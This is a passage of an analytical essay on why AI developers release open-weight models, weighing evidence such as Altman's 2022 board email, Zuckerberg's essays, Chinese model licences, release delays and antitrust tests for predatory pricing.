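The clearest written evidence that a developer wanted to use an open model to hold back competitors is an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to its board on 1 October 2022, two months before the company launched ChatGPT. He proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, which had recently published the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else released one. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

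Willison (2026) published this passage in July 2026 and attributes it to Musk's lawsuit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, which lists trial exhibits up to 1 May 2026, does not include it, but the court had also unsealed thousands of pages before the trial.

OpenAI was the leader at the time. According to a draft book chapter that Heath found among the exhibits, Altman had privately demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates and a group of Microsoft researchers that August. Altman was proposing to give away a model far weaker than OpenAI's best. His plan was to make it harder for new competitors to get started, which differs from rent denial by a laggard, who publishes a strong model to push down the price of a stronger one.

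Suppose a startup needs $20 million to train a model like GPT-3 and expects to earn $50 million by selling access to it. Investors would probably back it. If OpenAI gives away an equivalent model, the startup might expect to earn only $5 million, and investors will stay away. The startup then never gets the revenue or experience it would need to build something better. OpenAI loses whatever it was still earning from GPT-3 but keeps charging for its stronger models.

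The email is a good example of written proof of such intent. Altman wrote it before the decision and explained whom the release would harm and how. It also passes the test of the imaginary grant, because the funding argument for the release would have disappeared if somebody had promised to replace every dollar that new AI companies lost to it.

Altman's message to the board still doesn't show that discouraging competitors was the decisive motive. He was trying to persuade the board, and some of its members worried about safety, so they might have welcomed fewer powerful open models for reasons unrelated to profit. Despite Altman's stated wish to discourage competitors, OpenAI seems never to have released the model. When he announced plans for an open model in the spring of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would be the company's first since GPT-2 in 2019.

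### The argument over Stability

Altman's colleagues did not all want the same thing. Heath reproduces text messages from 2022 between Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, and others. In them, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Heath gives no month, so the exchange may have come before or after Altman's email.

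Murati objected to rushing. She wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible and set standards for the growing number of developers eager to build things, which she thought would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition in the long run. But releasing something within a couple of weeks because Stability was about to publish a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations".

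Murati's reasons were mostly about ecosystem capture, though she also counted weaker competition as a benefit. Sutskever named Stability and wanted to hurt it. That wish might have been decisive if OpenAI had rushed a model out that month, since Murati would have waited, but it might have made no difference to a release six months later. An outsider therefore needs to know whose argument prevailed, and can't learn that from a single message, however blunt.

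Altman later gave a quite different explanation in public. In early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek was winning praise for its open models, a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed another open-source strategy, according to Vice. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. Admitting a mistake is somewhat against a chief executive's interest, but this admission did him little harm and fit the enthusiasm for open models that week. The 2022 email doesn't prove it insincere, because the two statements are more than two years apart and concern different plans. But someone who read only the Reddit answer would not guess that Altman had once valued an open model because it would deprive new competitors of funding.

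### Sutskever's email of January 2016

OpenAI was once behind too. When it started in December 2015, Google's DeepMind was far ahead, and Musk told the founding team they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence.

A few weeks later, Musk forwarded a warning that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. The archive hides the original sender's name, but The Verge identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, though, he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" and gave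 recruitment as the reason. Musk answered "Yup".

Sutskever's statement is highly informative because it was private, came early, and would have embarrassed a new organisation that was presenting itself as open. In it, he gave a motive for openness and predicted when openness would end.

In another email in the archive, from November 2015, Brockman wrote that the draft announcement of OpenAI should appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote two weeks later that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The drafts they were discussing promised to spread AI as broadly as possible. The founders may well have believed in this goal, but they also chose the wording to attract recruits, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that they did.

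In March 2016 a fact checker for the magazine Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so was best for the world in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share dangerous technology immediately. This was nearly the same plan that Sutskever had described in private, except that Brockman didn't mention recruiting as a reason for sharing. His answer would have let a reader predict OpenAI's behaviour correctly without knowing all the reasons for it.

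These emails were about sharing research, and in 2016 nobody was earning large profits from language models, so there was little profit to deny rivals. Two years later, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested that openness might instead help a rival. In an email quoted by The Verge, he wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was right. Karpathy's argument applies more to methods than to weights, because a leader can learn a new technique from a weaker competitor's paper but has little use for that competitor's finished model.

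### What the litigants left out

The public has these emails because each side in a lawsuit thought they would help its case. When OpenAI (2024) responded to Musk's suit in March 2024, it quoted Sutskever's message to show that Musk had accepted that the company would become less open. The main text of the post ended the quotation just before the clause about recruiting. Someone who read only the main text would learn that the founders never meant to share everything forever, but not why they meant to share everything at first.

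OpenAI's lawyer brought up the same exchange at the trial and asked whether Musk's company, xAI, had made its advanced Grok models open source. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Musk was under oath, but "it will" is a promise about the future, and he made it while accusing someone else of not being open enough.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI considered an open model in 2022 or show what was in the messages that neither side wanted a jury to see.

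### Zuckerberg's essays

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has written more about openness than the head of any other large developer, and he has changed his position twice. On 23 July 2024, in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024), he announced Llama 3.1 405B, which he called the first open-source model at the frontier. Part of the essay appeals to the public good. In a passage quoted by LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), he wrote that open source would give more people access to AI and keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), doubters replied that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model.

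Zuckerberg also explained what Meta would gain. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed models the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. If many other companies used Llama, they would improve the tools and chips that Meta needed to run it. Meta doesn't make its money selling access to models, so publishing one costs it little revenue. He had given investors similar reasons on an earnings call that February, adding that openness helps with recruiting.

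The point about revenue is the most informative, because it makes the release look less generous. Outsiders can also check it, since this reason for publishing the models weakens if Meta starts selling access to them. Meta would still get all the gains Zuckerberg listed, such as cheap models and better tools, if the imaginary grant compensated OpenAI for its losses. Those gains therefore suggest that Meta wants cheap inputs and doesn't need its rivals to lose money. A commenter on LWN guessed that Zuckerberg really wanted to avoid being tied to Microsoft, which is close to what he had said openly.

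A company that wanted to deny OpenAI its profits would be unlikely to say so in an essay, so the lack of such a statement in Zuckerberg's proves little. The self-interested reasons he did give matter more, because they could have been enough on their own to motivate the release.

Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) compared this with his 2024 essay, which had called open source necessary for a good future with AI. The retreat is informative because he lost some credibility with the people he had been trying to win over. The reason he gave is much less informative, because he would have cited safety whether he feared misuse or had decided to start charging.

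The third essay appeared on 10 August 2026 and ran to more than 6,000 words. On the same day, Meta opened the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) connects the return to openness with Meta's new research division being up and running. Safety can't easily explain both changes of direction. By August 2026, AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times, according to Fortune (2026), so the danger remained. Meta did offer a new safeguard by letting its independent board approve the safety criteria for releases.

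Zuckerberg also wrote more directly about his competitors, in passages quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. He argued that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and that if those labs lead, large institutions will gain power over individuals. This is the closest he comes to saying that he wants his rivals to fail. But he objects to their influence, and would presumably still object if they led without making any money. Lowering their profits could be one way to stop them from leading, though he didn't propose it.

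The essay was partly aimed at Washington. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. An American developer that publishes its models would want looser rules whether it was trying to win users, hurt its rivals or spread a technology it believed in. Zuckerberg would have revealed more about Meta's motives by asking for a rule that made its own business harder.

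### What Chinese developers have said

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, seldom gives interviews. In July 2024, about six months before DeepSeek became famous outside China, he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection. He said that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, and that researchers find it rewarding when other people build on their work. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business, and said the company lost nothing by publishing.

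Liang also denied trying to start the price war among Chinese developers that followed DeepSeek's release of a cheap model that spring. He said the company had just set its price a little above its costs.

Liang's remarks about researchers served his interests, because he was hiring and an interview about scientific ambition is good advertising. His denial that DeepSeek set out to undercut its larger rivals is harder to discount, because Chinese readers might have admired a small company for doing so. But those rivals included Alibaba and ByteDance, which a small company might not want to provoke. His most useful claim is that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because if that is true, the release doesn't need a hidden motive to explain it. The claim was more plausible in 2024, when DeepSeek had few paying customers to lose.

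Chinese developers are also frank about their shortage of chips. An analyst named Chan told Scientific American that "they talk about it all the time". Chan thinks the shortage makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Admitting to a shortage is mildly against a company's interest, since customers may worry about whether it can serve them, but it also makes the company's engineers look ingenious.

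Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each had to publish a prospectus. The passages on strategy deserve less attention than the accounts, because investors can check revenue figures more easily than stated motives. Z.ai earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, and MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps. Neither relied mainly on selling other businesses access to a model over the internet, the income that open weights threaten most directly. MiniMax therefore had little to lose by publishing its weights, much as Zuckerberg said of Meta. Z.ai had somewhat more to lose, because a customer with good engineers can download the weights and install the model without paying.

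Nothing like Altman's email has come out of Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, but that is only weak evidence that they aren't practising rent denial. OpenAI's messages became public because a co-founder sued in an American court, which can force companies to hand over internal correspondence. Chinese courts rarely demand anything comparable. Suppose that half of all rent-denying developers write such a message, and that outsiders eventually see one in 25 of those messages. The chance of seeing nothing is then 98% if a developer is practising rent denial and about 100% if it isn't. An observer who initially gave rent denial a 50% chance should lower that to about 49.5%.

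## Reading the licence, the model's size and the delay

Outsiders will probably never see most developers' internal messages, but anyone can read a licence. The terms of a release are also better evidence than a developer's essay about openness, because the developer has to accept their consequences.

A developer that mainly wants to lower what its rivals can charge should let every hosting provider sell its best model without paying a fee, from the day the model is announced. Terms that make hosting slower or more expensive take some of the pressure off rivals' prices, so they count against rent denial as the decisive motive.

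Generous terms are weaker evidence in the other direction, because developers choose them for many other reasons. Suppose that 15% of developers whose decisive motive is rent denial would charge hosts, compared with 45% of all others. An observer who starts with a 50% probability of rent denial should lower it to 25% on seeing a fee, but raise it only to about 61% on seeing none. These percentages are invented, but a fee is the stronger evidence as long as most developers of either kind charge nothing.

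### What the licences require

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". Any host could sell the model without asking Moonshot for permission.

The K3 licence of July 2026 keeps that condition and adds the one about hosting. Moonshot AI defines a hosting business as one that gives outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Marketplaces that only pass requests to someone else's computers are exempt, as are finished products with the model built into particular features. A coding company that now pays Anthropic could therefore run K3 on its own machines, build it into its product and pay Moonshot nothing.

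The $20 million threshold applies to a corporate group's total revenue, from any source. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that a startup earning $19 million a year entirely from selling model access would fall below it, while a cloud giant that had just begun to offer K3 would exceed it. In China, the threshold currently affects only the big platforms, since SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access, took in about $7.7 million in 2025.

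Other developers draw the line in different places:

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | – |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts | $20 million a year, whole group |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts; makers of coding and office assistants | $50 million a year, whole group |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hosts; makers of coding and office assistants | Any revenue |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody (Apache 2.0) | – |
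| MiniMax M3 | Sellers of products that use it | $20 million a year from the product |
| Mistral's Devstral 2 | Any company | $20 million a month, whole group |
| Meta's Llama | Any company | 700 million monthly users |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts, which must pass a security review | $10 billion a year, whole group |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nobody (MIT) | – |

Alibaba's terms fit rent denial worst. Besides hosts, they cover any "AI Work Assistant", which the newer licence on Qwen's Flash-Next page defines as a standalone product mainly for coding or office work. It gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples, and it exempts translation tools and shopping assistants. So Alibaba lets people build most things on its model, but a large coding company that wants to replace Claude with Qwen has to ask first. Protecting Qoder explains the clause much better than rent denial does, because a developer trying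 to take revenue from Anthropic would be unlikely to make that switch harder.

GLM-5.2 is MIT-licensed, and so is the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Huxiu. The full GLM-5.3 has its own licence, although press accounts often describe Z.ai's GLM models as MIT-licensed. noze's *GLM-5.3* calls this licence close to MIT except for one clause that applies above $10 billion. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, reports that hosts of that size must pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use. There is no charge, and only a few giant cloud companies are large enough to need the review. It could slow the model's spread through the largest clouds, but smaller hosts can sell the model in the meantime, so the clause is little evidence for or against rent denial.

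DeepSeek V4 Pro is under the MIT licence. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a host's copy of the model card for the August version, states this, and the chipmaker's compressed version, AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-MXFP4* (2026), carries the same licence. Of the strongest Chinese models in the table, DeepSeek V4 Pro has the licence that looks most like what a developer trying to deny rivals their profits would choose.

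Meta's Llama licence is harder to interpret. Companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users can use the models commercially for free, and larger ones need Meta's permission, according to Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models*. The threshold leaves specialist hosts free to compete on price, which would suit a developer trying to reduce OpenAI's profits. It would equally suit a developer that wanted cheap models and better tools for its own apps, without giving a free model to the few companies big enough to challenge those apps.

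A restriction can also have nothing to do with money or rivals. MiniMax's video model H3 excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they apply for permission. Huxiu reports that a MiniMax representative said American users were excluded because of a copyright suit by Hollywood studios, and that the company gave unsettled regulation as its main reason for excluding European and British users. An observer should find out why a clause exists before treating it as evidence about rent denial.

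### What Moonshot asks hosts to pay

The K3 licence mentions no fee and only requires large hosts to reach an agreement. The 30% figure comes from press reports. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), summarising a Reuters story from late August, says Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the three companies' cloud revenue from K3. The sources were anonymous, the talks were at an early stage, and a deal was uncertain. According to Wallstreetcn, the two sides still had to settle how to count the revenue, what usage data Moonshot would see, and how to audit sales. K3's revenue is hard to count for a company like Microsoft, which may sell the model as one item in a large contract with a discount on the whole bundle.

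There are smaller deals. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 20 July that it would share with Moonshot the revenue from Kimi tokens and other income from their partnership. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement to Reuters. Huxiu reports that DigitalOcean is paying partly for help with running the model efficiently and for early access to the next one. A developer that wanted hosts to sell its model cheaply might provide these services for free.

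A 30% share of outside clouds' Kimi sales could matter a great deal to Moonshot. In a hypothetical example from Wallstreetcn, those clouds sell $1 billion of Kimi services in a year, which would give Moonshot $300 million. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same figure for Moonshot's entire annual recurring revenue (current sales scaled up to a year) as of June 2026. But as of late August no company accounts showed significant income from such deals, and Moonshot may not be able to keep asking for 30%, because hosts can switch if another open model becomes as good and its licence is free.

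The clause also exposes Moonshot to American regulators. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government stop a company from downloading published weights, since this may count as an exempt transfer of information. But a contract with Moonshot is clearly a transaction, which the Commerce Department could block or sanctions could forbid. By requiring contracts, Moonshot made it easier for Washington to stop American companies from hosting K3. A company that mainly wanted to take revenue from leading American AI companies would have had good reason to avoid that risk.

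Software companies have written similar clauses without aiming to deny rivals their profits. Huxiu compares the new licences with those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, which changed their terms after cloud companies began selling their free software as a service. The three companies wanted a share of the money others were making from their work, which is also the simplest explanation for Moonshot's clause.

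### What happened to K3's price

In the first section's price calculation, competition between hosts pushed the open model's price down to the cost of running it. This had not happened with K3 by the end of August. Most hosts had started at Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens. When Wallstreetcn compared prices, the American hosts Together AI and Modal were still charging about that much, and DigitalOcean charged slightly less.

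Wallstreetcn finds the clustering odd, since hosts pay different amounts for chips and run them with different software, but it has no evidence that Moonshot fixed a common price. The identical prices don't show that Moonshot's fee keeps prices high, because GLM-5.3, which carries no such fee, shows the same pattern. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the model at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists the same prices for its standard service. Hosts may copy a list price while customers are plentiful and computers are scarce. We can't tell from prices at a single moment how much of the $15 is the fee.

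A free licence doesn't guarantee a low price either. On 13 August, DeepSeek published the new V4 Pro weights under the MIT licence and raised the price of its own service. The peak-hour price of a million output tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27, still far less than K3's price. In leaked notes from an investor meeting, quoted by Huxiu, Liang Wenfeng said that third parties could not match DeepSeek's costs. If he was right, other hosts could not hold the price down, and DeepSeek chose to let it rise. Higher prices at busy hours suggest that it was short of computers. Whatever the reason, a developer intent on squeezing OpenAI's margins would have been reluctant to raise the price of the alternative.

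An observer who relied on licences alone would misjudge DeepSeek, because its pricing, unlike its licence, is not what we'd expect from rent denial. Z.ai is similar. It charges hosts nothing, but in the first quarter of 2026 it raised the price of its own service by 83%, and usage still grew by 400%.

### Whether a taxed model still undercuts the leader

One could object that the fee hardly protects the leader if K3 is still much cheaper after its developer has taken a share. RedMonk estimates that K3 costs about half as much as Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5.

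The reply is right about the effect. Suppose the leader charges $45 for a million output tokens and hosts charge $15 for K3, of which they pay Moonshot 30%, or $4.50. Suppose also that without the fee, competition would bring the hosts' price down to $10.50. A customer who switches from the leader to K3 saves $30, compared with $34.50 without the fee. About seven-eighths of the saving remains, so most customers who would switch without the fee will still switch with it.

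But the fee still tells us something about what Moonshot wanted, because it could have chosen to do more damage and took the money instead. A leader whose price is limited by K3 can charge $4.50 more when hosts charge $4.50 more. Suppose hosts sell 10 trillion output tokens of K3 in a year, while the leader sells 50 trillion for jobs that K3 could also do. The fee then brings Moonshot $45 million and lets the leader keep $225 million that it would otherwise have lost. Moonshot would accept this only if a dollar of the leader's losses was worth less than 20 cents to it. If sales volumes stay the same, the general rule is:

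value to the developer of $1 of the leader's losses < hosts' sales of the open model ÷ leader's competing sales

This gives an upper limit on how much Moonshot cares about hurting the leader. The limit is tight when the leader still has most of the market. If hosts sold as much K3 as the leader sold of its own model, the limit would be a full dollar and we could learn almost nothing from the fee. The calculation also assumes that hosts pass the whole fee on to customers. Moonshot might also be taking the money now to train a model that would hurt the leader more next year.

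Even a tight limit doesn't rule out rent denial as the decisive motive. If Moonshot values each dollar of the leader's losses at 15 cents, a release that cost the leader $1 billion would be worth $150 million to Moonshot, which could tip a close decision about whether to publish at all. But if Moonshot really collects the fee, we can rule out that it cares about little except the leader's losses, because charging the fee would then be a mistake.

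### Which model the developer gives away

A developer can appear generous by publishing a model that threatens no competitor. A model's size, measured in parameters (its individual weights), is a rough guide to whether it poses a threat. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. RedMonk finds that Chinese open models usually have 70 billion or more, while American ones tend to be smaller and easier to run on a company's own hardware. It cites IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion or fewer, as an example of models meant for specific business tasks.

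Only a strong model can limit what a leader can charge for its best one, and at present strong models are nearly always large. A release meant to limit that price should therefore be large, a test that Chinese releases pass and most American ones fail. But a developer seeking reputation, or one without enough computers to serve its customers, would also publish its largest model, so passing is weak evidence of rent denial. Failing is stronger evidence against it, unless the release is aimed at newcomers. The model that Altman proposed giving away in 2022 was weak by OpenAI's standards but could still have discouraged people from funding startups.

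Comparing the terms a developer sets for its large and small models is more revealing. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but restricted the 2.4-trillion-parameter Max. Mistral, a French developer, did the same with its coding models in December 2025, as Willison (2026) records in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. The licence for the large Devstral 2 bars companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using it, while the small version is under Apache 2.0. A developer aiming at rent denial would do the reverse and put the fewest restrictions on the model that competes most directly with the leader's.

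eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) explains the split as a way to find customers. Developers start with the free small model, which can run on a laptop when compressed, and as their businesses grow they need the large one and have to pay Alibaba. That is ecosystem capture, though eWeek overstates it in suggesting that every successful company ends up paying. A retailer that uses Max internally owes nothing, however large it is.

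Size also affects how well a hosting clause can work. Charging hosts for a 27-billion-parameter model would be nearly pointless, because customers could run it themselves. K3 is too large for most customers to run, so Moonshot can charge the hosts they depend on. A model's size and its licence terms are therefore not independent evidence.

Developers can leave features out of the weights they release. Qwen's model card states that the published version of Max handles only text and always reasons step by step before answering. Alibaba's paid version also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning, and comes with built-in tools. Hosts can't offer these features just by running the weights, so a customer with scanned invoices to process has a reason to pay Alibaba, or to stay with a leader. Moonshot, by contrast, describes its release as the full K3 weights, and the model accepts text,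 images and video. On this sign, K3 fits rent denial better than Qwen, even though both developers want money from large hosts.

### The wait between launch and weights

Developers often sell a model through their own service before they publish the weights. RedMonk puts the usual wait at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and frequently 100 days or more for American ones, if the weights come at all. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 the same day and those of Llama 3.1 after 96 days, and it never published those of a later model called Behemoth.

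A delay matters more the sooner the model goes out of date. Suppose an open model can compete with a leader's best for 150 days, until the leader brings out something better. An 11-day wait, as with K3, wastes about 7% of that time, and a 100-day wait wastes two-thirds of it. The long American waits are therefore strong evidence against rent denial, while the Chinese waits are too short to be much evidence either way.

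One fact about K3's 11-day delay does fit poorly with the rent-denial reading. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within three days of the launch, so for about a week new customers couldn't subscribe and no other host could sell them the model. A developer eager to take customers from Anthropic would have wanted to release the weights as soon as its own computers were full.

The delay may have an innocent explanation, because hosts need time to prepare for a model of this size. Modal worked with Moonshot and the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, so that K3 would work on the day the weights came out. DigitalOcean had to choose hardware, adapt its software and check the results against Moonshot's own tests. If Moonshot spent the wait on such work, the delay helped hosts sell K3, which a rent-denying developer would also want. To find out, one would have to ask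 hosts when they first received the weights.

RedMonk thinks that safety reviews once explained most delays, but that commercial reasons are now much more likely. GLM-5.3 is an exception, by Z.ai's account. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai then released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. A developer using safety as an excuse to prolong its exclusive sales would probably have waited until the deadline.

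### Code and papers

Hosts need some documentation to run a model, so a developer aiming at rent denial would supply it. The model card for DeepSeek V4 Pro includes launch commands, recommended settings and instructions for converting the weights. These help hosts sell the model, whatever DeepSeek's reason for publishing them. Training code and a paper on methods don't help hosts, so a developer that publishes them probably wants recruits or scientific credit, or believes in openness.

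A licence's wording doesn't show whether the developer has released training code. Moonshot's licence for K3 defines the software it covers as including "inference and training code", while the Qwen Community License for Flash-Next mentions only inference code, which runs the model. Moonshot's definition lets people use training code if they have it, but it doesn't oblige Moonshot to release any. An observer has to look for the code itself and check that someone else could train a model with it.

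Withholding the training code is weak evidence of rent denial. Most commercial developers have reason to keep useful code from competitors, whatever their motive for publishing the weights.

### Releases near a rival's launch or a funding round

A single open model release within days of a rival's launch is weak evidence of a plan, because leading developers launch things so often that coincidences are common. Suppose they make 24 notable launches a year between them, at random dates. A release on any given day then has about a 37% chance of falling within three days of at least one. If a developer trying to spoil launches would manage such timing 60% of the time, one close release has a likelihood ratio of only 0.60/0.37, or about 1.6. Five close releases out of five would give a ratio of about 11, which is worth taking seriously.

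Even then, the pattern wouldn't show that the developer wanted its rival to lose money. A company seeking attention might choose the same week because journalists were already writing about AI. One could distinguish these motives by checking whether the developer also postpones its release when a rival postpones a launch at short notice. If it does, the date depended on the rival.

A release is easier to connect with the developer's own fundraising. Three days after K3's launch, news came out that Moonshot had told investors it might list in Hong Kong within six months, and that it was finishing a funding round at a valuation above $30 billion. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) adds that the company had been preparing the listing before K3 appeared. Moonshot has since filed confidentially, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially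 for Hong Kong IPO*, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost.

A company about to sell shares wants to look technically impressive and show that it can make money. Publishing a model near the frontier demonstrates its technical ability, and a clause that makes large hosts negotiate helps show that it can earn revenue. The listing can explain both the openness of K3 and the limits on it, whereas rent denial explains only the openness. This doesn't prove that Moonshot chose the date with investors in mind, since it could have finished training in July by chance.

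Some Chinese releases also came out close together. DeepSeek published its new V4 Pro weights on 13 August, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B the next day. On 26 August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. So many models came out that month that some overlap was likely even without planning. If the developers chose these dates deliberately, they were probably competing with each other for users and attention.

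## Testing whether a release would pay if rivals lost nothing

Licences and release dates are indirect evidence of motive. A more direct approach is to estimate whether the developer would have gained from the release even if no rival had lost anything by it. Courts and economists have worked for decades on the similar problem of telling whether a company cut prices to win customers or to ruin a competitor, since the price cuts look the same. Some of their methods don't apply to a model that anyone can download for free.

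### Comparing the price with the cost

Areeda and Turner (1975), in *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, proposed comparing a company's price with its costs. They argued that even a monopolist should be free to charge as little as marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Company accounts rarely show that figure, so Areeda and Turner suggested using average variable cost, the total of the costs that vary with output divided by the number of units.

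Suppose a bakery spends $2 a loaf on flour, fuel and wages, and another $1 a loaf on rent. At $2.50 a loaf it loses money overall, but each sale still helps pay the rent, so the price is acceptable. At $1.80 the bakery would lose less by closing, and Areeda and Turner would treat a monopolist who charged that little as a predator. They ignore the rent because the bakery owes it no matter what price it sets.

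Once a developer has trained a model, the training cost is fixed, and another copy of the weights costs almost nothing. A price of zero is therefore about equal to marginal cost. Every open release passes a test for pricing below marginal cost, whatever the release's purpose, so the test can't help identify the motive.

### Looking at what the seller gives up

A developer that publishes its weights gives up money that customers would have paid. In 1981, Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed a definition of predation that accounts for such losses. Under their definition, as restated in *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016), a price is predatory if it would not have been worth charging had the rival been certain to stay viable.

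Giving up profit isn't suspicious in itself. A company that builds a factory also earns less now in the hope of taking customers from competitors later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report the department withdrew in 2009, therefore rejected a simple profit-sacrifice test for monopoly cases. It was more favourable to the no-economic-sense test but opposed having courts rely on that test alone.

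The economist Gregory Werden is a leading advocate of the no-economic-sense test. As R. Hewitt Pate, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describes it, a court judges whether the conduct would have made economic sense even if it did not reduce competition. The court has to use the information the company had at the time. For Moonshot, that means what it expected in July 2026 to gain from K3, regardless of how sales turned out.

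The test has two versions, which can give different answers. Suppose publishing a model would bring in $40 million apart from any harm to rivals, while keeping it closed would bring in $50 million. The release passes the looser version because it makes some profit, but it fails the stricter one because keeping the model closed would make more. The stricter version is the useful one here, since a developer that cared only about its own profit would have kept this model closed.

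### Earning the losses back

American courts add another requirement for predatory pricing, which comes from a dispute over cheap cigarettes. In 1980 Liggett, a struggling manufacturer, began selling cigarettes in plain packets for about 30% less than branded ones. Brown & Williamson, which was losing customers to them, introduced its own plain packets in 1984 and gave wholesalers bigger discounts. Liggett sued, alleging that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices, so that fewer smokers would abandon expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court trebled before overturning the verdict.

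The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993) also went against Liggett. The justices accepted that a reasonable jury could find that Brown & Williamson had meant to harm competition and had sold below cost for 18 months. But Liggett also had to show a reasonable prospect of recoupment, meaning that Brown & Williamson could later earn back its losses by charging more than a competitive price. Brown & Williamson had 11–12% of the market, so the industry would have had to make about $9 in extra profit for every $1 Brown & Williamson lost, with its competitors collecting the other $8.

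The requirement exists because the law is meant to protect competition and, through it, consumers. If prices never rise again, the price cut has only made cigarettes cheaper for consumers. The U.S. Supreme Court added that even pure malice towards a competitor does not break antitrust law on its own, so a court can rule for a company even when it is sure the company wanted to hurt its rival.

### Wallace v. IBM

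In 2006 an appeals court applied this reasoning to free software. Daniel Wallace wanted to sell an operating system to compete with Linux, and sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell for conspiring to make Linux available at an unbeatable price. Linux's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets people copy and change the software. Anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same licence and can't charge for the software itself.

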